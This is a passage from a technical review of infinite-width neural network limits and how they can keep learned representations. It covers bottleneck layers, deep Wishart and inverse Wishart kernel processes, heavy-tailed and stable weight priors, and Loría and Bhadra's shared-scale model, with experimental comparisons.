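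### Narrow layers between infinite ones

Aitchison proposed a network in which infinitely wide layers alternate with narrow ones. Each narrow layer, or bottleneck, computes $N$ weighted sums of the infinitely many activities below it and applies no activation function. A second set of random weights expands these $N$ numbers into infinitely many pre-activations, to which the network then applies its nonlinearity. The layers above a bottleneck therefore receive information about the input only through its $N$ numbers.

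Once the kernel of the bottleneck is known, the Cho and Saul formula gives the kernel of the infinite layers exactly, which keeps the mathematics simple. The randomness comes from the bottleneck, whose kernel is an average over only $N$ Gaussian units and so has the same Wishart distribution as the kernel of a linear layer of width $N$.

Suppose a bottleneck with a single unit, $a(x)=w\cdot x$, feeds an infinite layer of threshold units without biases. The kernel entry for two inputs is 1 if $a$ has the same sign on both, because every threshold unit then responds to them identically, and $-1$ if the signs differ. For inputs with a similarity of 0.8, the signs agree under the prior with probability $1-\arccos(0.8)/\pi$, or 80 per cent. With one output and a noise variance of 0.25, labels of 1 and $-1$ reduce this probability to 10 per cent, and labels of 1 and 1 raise it to 99 per cent. With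 an infinitely wide bottleneck, the entry would be 0.59 whatever the labels.

This posterior has spread and depends on the labels. A bottleneck can also reverse the order of similarities, which a fixed ReLU kernel cannot do for inputs of equal length. For example, a single unit might have one sign on the red car and the blue car and the opposite sign on the red barn, even if the red car's pixels are closer to the barn's than to the blue car's.

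The part of the network between one bottleneck and the next is an ordinary network with an infinite hidden layer, so on its own it becomes a Gaussian process. One would expect the whole network to become a chain of Gaussian processes, called a deep Gaussian process. This needs a proof because Neal's limit holds for a fixed list of inputs, whereas the inputs to the upper part are random outputs of the lower part and change as the layers widen. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives a proof and notes that people had found the result intuitive but had not proved it.

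The best evidence that bottlenecks help comes from Pleiss and Cunningham, whose deep Gaussian processes have the same structure and usually predicted best with one or two units per layer. The main objection is that bottlenecks avoid the infinite limit instead of repairing it. The kernel is random only because the bottleneck layers are finite, and it becomes fixed again if they widen too, so the modeller has to choose $N$.

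Inference is also difficult because, as Aitchison and colleagues show, rotating the units of a bottleneck leaves the posterior probability unchanged. In the one-unit example, a unit that is positive on cars and negative on barns is as probable as its mirror image, so the posterior mean of its activity is zero on every input. Variational inference, a common shortcut, replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, such as Gaussians with adjustable means. A single Gaussian fits this posterior poorly, because it either centres on one mirror image and misses the other, or centres on zero and describes neither.

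### Drawing the kernels directly

Aitchison and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding the units and treating the kernels themselves as the unknowns, since a kernel is the same for every rotation. In what they call a deep kernel process, each layer's kernel is a random draw from a distribution whose mean is the value given by the deterministic recursion:

$$\mathbb E\big[K^{(\ell)}\mid K^{(\ell-1)}\big]=F\big(K^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

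This requires $F$ to be computable from the kernel of the layer below, without the activities themselves. The ReLU formula meets this condition. So does any kernel that depends only on the distance between activity vectors, because the mean squared difference per unit is $K(x,x)-2K(x,x')+K(x',x')$. The distribution must also be consistent, meaning that adding test inputs to the table leaves the distribution over the training inputs unchanged.

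If the draws are Wishart with $N$ degrees of freedom, the process is exactly the bottleneck network described above. Variational inference is still awkward, because $N$ controls both the variance of a Wishart matrix and its rank. An approximate posterior must have the same rank as the prior, so it cannot become more certain about the kernel while keeping the same mean. Aitchison and colleagues therefore switch to the inverse Wishart distribution, the distribution of the inverse of a Wishart matrix:

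$$K^{(\ell)}\sim\mathcal W^{-1}\big(\delta\,F(K^{(\ell-1)}),\ \delta+P+1\big).$$

The mean is still $F(K^{(\ell-1)})$, and the positive number $\delta$ acts as the width. As $\delta$ goes to infinity, the kernel becomes fixed. The model learns $\delta$ for each layer, so it can recover the fixed kernel where the data support it.

The inverse Wishart also has a simple exact posterior when Gaussian data depend on it directly. In the one-input example, with a prior mean of 1 and a noiseless label $y$, the posterior mean of the kernel is

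$$\mathbb E[g\mid y]=\frac{\delta+y^2}{\delta+1}.$$

A label of 3 raises it to 1.73 if $\delta=10$ and to 1.08 if $\delta=100$. For deeper models, Aitchison and colleagues use an approximate posterior of the same form, in which a learned matrix replaces $y^2$ and moves the kernel away from the value given by the recursion.

Aitchison and colleagues point out that without a nonlinear transformation after each draw, an inverse Wishart prior gives the same distribution over functions as multiplying a fixed kernel by one random number. The draw is much more useful when a nonlinearity follows it. At the input layer, the kernel becomes $x^\top\Omega\,x'/d$, where $\Omega$ is a random $d\times d$ matrix. Automatic relevance determination corresponds to a diagonal $\Omega$, which can only stretch or shrink individual input components. A full matrix can also do this along any other direction. With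 100 components, the full matrix has 5,050 free entries instead of 100.

Aitchison and colleagues compared this model with a fixed kernel and a deep Gaussian process on nine regression datasets. All three had two hidden layers, learned a scale for each input component, and used 100 inducing points. With ReLU kernels, the inverse Wishart process had a higher test log-likelihood than the fixed kernel on seven datasets, tied on *energy*, and was lower by 0.01 on *kin8nm*. The gains were modest, for example from $-2.46$ to $-2.40$ on *boston* and from $-0.77$ to $-0.64$ on *yacht*. With squared exponential kernels, the inverse Wishart process did better than the fixed kernel on five datasets and worse on three. The fixed kernel could also rescale its inputs, so these gains suggest that the random kernels learned more than which inputs matter.

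On images, the process reached 97.7 per cent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 96.5 for the fixed kernel, and 50.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.4. Both CIFAR-10 figures are far below the 58.6 per cent that an exact fully connected Gaussian process achieved in the experiments described earlier. Using only 100 inducing points therefore lowered accuracy by more than the random kernel raised it, and part of the gain may come from making better use of so few points. The deep Gaussian process usually did worst on the regression datasets, but Aitchison and colleagues left out the skip connections it normally needs.

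*A variational approximate posterior for the deep Wishart process* (2021) and *An Improved Variational Approximate Posterior for the Deep Wishart Process* (2023) return to the Wishart version, which is equivalent to a deep Gaussian process. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) presents this reformulation as a way to make inference in deep models easier.

Loría and Bhadra complain that deep kernel processes rely on "artificial noise", which would not arise in an ordinary Bayesian neural network as its width goes to infinity, and that the modeller's choice of noise distribution is partly subjective. This is only partly right for the Wishart version, because a network with finite bottlenecks produces exactly that noise. The complaint is stronger against the inverse Wishart version, which does not correspond to any known network. Aitchison and colleagues defend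 it by pointing out that a Wishart matrix with as many degrees of freedom as inputs has many eigenvalues near zero, which erase information about the input. An inverse Wishart matrix has no eigenvalues near zero, and in this respect it resembles a layer with a strong residual connection. This makes the inverse Wishart a reasonable choice, but the main reason for using it is still that it makes inference easier.

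### Weights with infinite variance

Neal had already found that a prior with infinite variance on the output weights keeps some randomness in the kernel at infinite width, without narrow layers or added noise. A few of these weights can be large enough for individual hidden units to matter, a property Neal found lacking in the Gaussian case.

The natural candidates are the symmetric stable distributions, which have an index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. The Gaussian has $\alpha=2$ and the Cauchy has $\alpha=1$. For $\alpha<2$ the density falls only as $|v|^{-(\alpha+1)}$ at large $|v|$, so the variance is infinite. The sum of $N$ independent copies has the same distribution as $N^{1/\alpha}$ times one copy, so the output needs a factor of $N^{-1/\alpha}$ instead of $N^{-1/2}$.

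With 10,000 hidden units and Cauchy output weights, the largest weight after this scaling has a median size of about 0.9, and this stays about the same with ten million units. The largest of 10,000 Gaussian weights is only about 0.04.

Neal showed that the output at a single input then has a stable distribution. Der and Lee, in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, completed the analysis in 2005 by deriving the joint distribution for any list of inputs when the hidden activities are bounded:

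$$\mathbb E\Big[e^{\,i\sum_k t_kf(x_k)}\Big]=\exp\Big(-\sigma^\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big|\sum_k t_k\,h(x_k)\Big|^\alpha\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the output weights. For $\alpha=2$ the exponent is quadratic in the $t_k$, so the process is Gaussian. For smaller $\alpha$, with step units and one-dimensional inputs, stable weights give functions with sudden jumps instead of Neal's locally Brownian ones, and each large jump comes from one hidden unit with a large output weight.

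To see the random kernel, write each output weight as $v_j=\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is Gaussian and $\lambda_j$ is a random variance. Given the hidden layer and the variances, the output is Gaussian with kernel

$$K(x,x')=\sum_j\lambda_j\,h_j(x)\,h_j(x').$$

This is the kernel of the hidden layer with each unit weighted by its influence on the output. The weighted sum stays random because a few terms dominate it. An unweighted average would still converge to a fixed value, since almost all units have negligible influence and keep their prior. If the labels are evidence for a jump at a particular place, an influential unit that switches there becomes more probable under the posterior. Such a unit is close to what Neal meant by a hidden feature.

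In *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022) analysed networks of any depth in which each hidden unit has its own random variance, shared by all its outgoing weights. They assume that the variances in a layer add up to a finite total as the layer widens. If the largest variance in every layer goes to zero, the network becomes an ordinary Gaussian process. Otherwise, the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes with a random kernel.

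A heavy-tailed prior on the variances does not always keep the kernel random. If the variances are independent inverse gamma variables with a finite mean, each divided by the width, their sum converges to a constant by the law of large numbers and the limit is Gaussian. The horseshoe prior, popular for sparse models, has much heavier tails and does keep the kernel random. The kernel can also stay random without heavy tails. If each unit independently has variance 1 with probability $2/N$ and variance 0 otherwise, the number of active units approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 2 as the width $N$ grows. The network then behaves like a finite one with a random width, and about 14 per cent of draws have no active units.

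Some of these priors also make the amount of randomness adjustable. In one example with ReLU units, Lee, Ayed and colleagues draw the variances from a beta distribution with a parameter $\beta$. By their formula, the kernel entry comparing an input with itself has variance $6/(2+\beta)$ when its mean is 1. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.41 for $\beta=1$ and 0.08 for $\beta=1{,}000$, even though the layer is infinitely wide in both cases.

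They trained networks with three hidden layers of 2,000 units on MNIST, using these priors as penalties. Test accuracy was 97.4 per cent with the Gaussian penalty and 97.9 per cent with the horseshoe. After they removed 95 per cent of the units in each layer, accuracy fell to 23.9 per cent for the Gaussian network but stayed at 97.9 per cent for the horseshoe network. The most influential units of the horseshoe network also responded to a more varied set of images. This is good evidence that the horseshoe prior concentrates useful features in a few units. However, these networks use a single best setting of the weights, so the experiment does not show how much a full posterior would learn.

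In a network with several outputs, if all the outgoing weights of a unit share a variance, a unit with a large variance is likely to influence every output. The labels for one output therefore provide evidence about features that the others use. With fully independent stable weights, the units that matter for one output are almost never the ones that matter for another. Lee, Ayed and colleagues note that the outputs of such a network are independent in the limit, as they are under Gaussian weights. Independent heavy-tailed weights therefore restore hidden features but not transfer between outputs.

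According to Loría and Bhadra, Peluchetti, Favaro and Fortini extended the stable limit to deep networks in 2020, and Bracale and colleagues later extended it to convolutional ones. These papers describe the prior and do not calculate posteriors. The objection to independent heavy-tailed weights is mainly practical, because inference has to identify the influential units. An earlier method by Loría and Bhadra did this for one hidden layer of sign units by enumerating the ways a unit can divide the inputs. The computation required grows as $P^{d+2}$ for $d$ input components, which limits the method to one or two.

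### One random scale per layer

Loría and Bhadra's deep version avoids the enumeration by sharing the random variances much more widely. It uses the fact that a Gaussian variable multiplied by the square root of an independent positive stable variable of index $\alpha/2$ is stable with index $\alpha$. They draw one such scale $s_\ell$ for each layer of weights after the first and multiply all the Gaussian weights in that layer by $\sqrt{s_\ell}$. In the first layer, they draw a separate scale $\tau_m$ for the weights out of each input component $m$. Every weight then has infinite variance, but the weights in a layer are no longer independent.

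Once the scales are known, the network has ordinary Gaussian weights, and the widths can go to infinity as usual. For ReLU units, the kernel therefore follows the recursion of Cho and Saul, except that a random table $A^{(\ell)}$ takes the place of $K^{(\ell-1)}$ on the right-hand side. With biases of variance 1,

$$A^{(1)}(x,x')=1+\sum_m\tau_m\,x_mx'_m,\qquad A^{(\ell)}(x,x')=1+s_\ell\,K^{(\ell-1)}(x,x')\quad\text{for }\ell\ge2.$$

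The kernel is fixed if $\alpha=2$, because every scale then equals 1. If $\alpha<2$, the scales are random, which makes the kernel random too. Loría and Bhadra prove that the posterior over the hidden features then depends on the labels, but only through the posterior over the scales.

They sample that posterior by updating the scales one at a time. For each scale, they propose a new value from the prior, recompute the kernel, and accept the proposal if it raises the likelihood. Otherwise they accept it with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. Each set of scales defines a Gaussian process, so they compute its predictions with the standard formulas and average them over the samples. They also give the noise variance a prior and sample it.

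The simulations use functions with jumps. In one dimension, the target is 0 for negative inputs and 5 for positive ones, with 40 training points and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The two-dimensional target adds jumps of the same size, and the ten-dimensional one is a sum of six sign functions, with 300 training points. The table gives root mean squared test errors on these simulations and three real datasets, both for models with one hidden layer and $\alpha=1$ and for two standard Gaussian process methods.

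| Data | Loría and Bhadra, deep method | Their earlier method | Bayesian Gaussian process | Gaussian process, maximum likelihood | Inverse Wishart process | Fixed ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Two inputs | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Ten inputs | 8.08 | – | 10.39 | 8.32 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| *boston* | 2.59 | – | 2.58 | 3.93 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
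| *energy* | 0.46 | – | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 2.18 |
| *yacht* | 0.31 | – | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 3.88 |

The deep method had the lowest error on *energy*, *yacht* and the ten-dimensional simulation, and was a close second on *boston*. Its uncertainty estimates were also realistic. On the three real datasets, its 90 per cent intervals contained 92, 87 and 95 per cent of the test labels, compared with 57, 49 and 90 per cent for the inverse Wishart process. The Bayesian Gaussian process had similar coverage, at 93, 97 and 95 per cent, and took about 17 minutes on *boston*, compared with six hours for the deep method.

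The comparison with the fixed ReLU kernel probably exaggerates the benefit. A Gaussian prediction with constant variance and a typical error of 2.18 can have an average log-likelihood of at most about $-2.2$. In the experiments of Aitchison and colleagues, the fixed kernel reached $-0.71$ on the same *energy* dataset, though with two hidden layers. The fixed kernel in the table therefore seems poorly fitted on *energy*, and the same calculation suggests this for *yacht*. The two ordinary Gaussian processes are more informative baselines, and the margins over the better of them are much smaller.

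### How much a shared scale can learn

Under Loría and Bhadra's prior, the kernel's posterior has spread and depends on the labels, so the prior satisfies the definition of representation learning used here. But a network with $d$ input components and $L$ hidden layers has only $d+L$ random scales. On the *boston* dataset, a kernel matrix with about 115,000 separate entries is controlled by just 14 of these scales.

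Williams described this mechanism in 1996. A prior on a shared weight variance (a hyperprior) prevents the Gaussian process limit. Williams's example was an inverse gamma prior on the variance of the output weights, which gives them a multivariate t distribution. Loría and Bhadra's main experiments use $\alpha=1$, which makes the stable scale an inverse gamma variable and their prior on the output weights a special case of Williams's example. Their scales on the input components are a form of automatic relevance determination with a stable prior, and their sampler follows the procedure that Williams recommended.

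Loría and Bhadra add a particular heavy-tailed hyperprior, a recursion that carries it through many layers, and evidence that it works well. Their complaint about artificial noise also applies to their own prior to some extent, because the modeller puts the randomness in from the start. The random scale multiplies every weight in a layer at any width, and the limit preserves it. With independent heavy-tailed weights, the randomness comes instead from the individual units.

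The scale of the output weights has an especially weak effect. Der and Lee showed that multiplying a Gaussian process by one random number leaves its mean prediction unchanged if there is no label noise. With label noise, the random number affects the mean only in the way that changing the noise variance would, like the learned scale in linear networks with large training sets.

The scales on the input components can do more, but only if the relevant features line up with the components. Consider the inputs $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.8. If their labels are 1 and $-1$, shrinking the scale of the first component can bring the similarity down to $-1$. Now rotate both inputs by 45 degrees, to about $(1.41,\,2.83)$ and $(2.83,\,1.41)$. Their similarity is still 0.8, but no choice of the two scales can lower it. The random matrix $\Omega$ in a deep kernel process could still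 lower it, because it can give weight to the difference between the two components. A bottleneck could also lower it, as could a hidden unit with independent incoming weights and a large output weight.

The following table compares the heavy-tailed priors by which weights share a random variance.

| Weights that share a random variance | Wide limit | What the labels can change | Several outputs |
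|---|---|---|---|
| All weights in a layer | Mixture of Gaussian processes | The size of the layer's weights | Dependent |
| All weights out of one input component | Mixture of Gaussian processes | Which components matter | Dependent |
| All weights out of one hidden unit, inverse gamma | Gaussian process | Nothing | Independent |
| All weights out of one hidden unit, horseshoe | Mixture of Gaussian processes | What a few influential units detect | Dependent |
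| None, with stable output weights | Stable process | What a few influential units detect, separately for each output | Independent |

If the weight variance has an inverse gamma prior, drawing it once for a whole layer prevents the Gaussian limit, as Williams observed. Drawing it independently for each unit does not, provided the prior has a finite mean, because the draws average out.

Sharing a scale also affects Loría and Bhadra's argument that stable processes can represent jumps and Gaussian processes cannot. The argument holds for independent stable weights on step units. But given its scales, their ReLU model is a Gaussian process with continuous functions, and averaging over the scales cannot create a discontinuity. Its close fit to the jumps must therefore come from extreme scales that make a continuous function very steep. When they raised $\alpha$ to 1.95 or 1.99, which keeps most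 scales close to 1, the model smoothed over the jump.

The simulations may also suit these scales well because every jump lies on a line or plane through the origin. A ReLU unit with one input, weight $w$ and bias $b$ has its kink at $-b/w$. A large input scale therefore moves the kinks of all the units towards the origin, where these targets change, so the simulations are an easier test than ones with jumps elsewhere would be.

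Adding layers made almost no difference in the ten-dimensional simulation, where the error stayed between 8.09 and 8.11 as the number of hidden layers rose from 2 to 15. Loría and Bhadra conjecture that one hidden layer is already rich enough for these targets. Another explanation is that each further layer adds only one number to fit to the labels.

A better test of the shared scales would compare them with an ordinary Cho and Saul kernel that has the same $d+L$ constants under a conventional hyperprior, using the same sampler for both. Loría and Bhadra do not report this comparison. The closest available comparison is with their earlier method, which infers the influential hidden units. On the two-dimensional function, its error was 0.57, compared with 0.86 for the shared scales. Some of that advantage probably comes from its sign units, which suit a target made of steps. The earlier method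 also took about seven times as long, and it was too slow to run with ten inputs.
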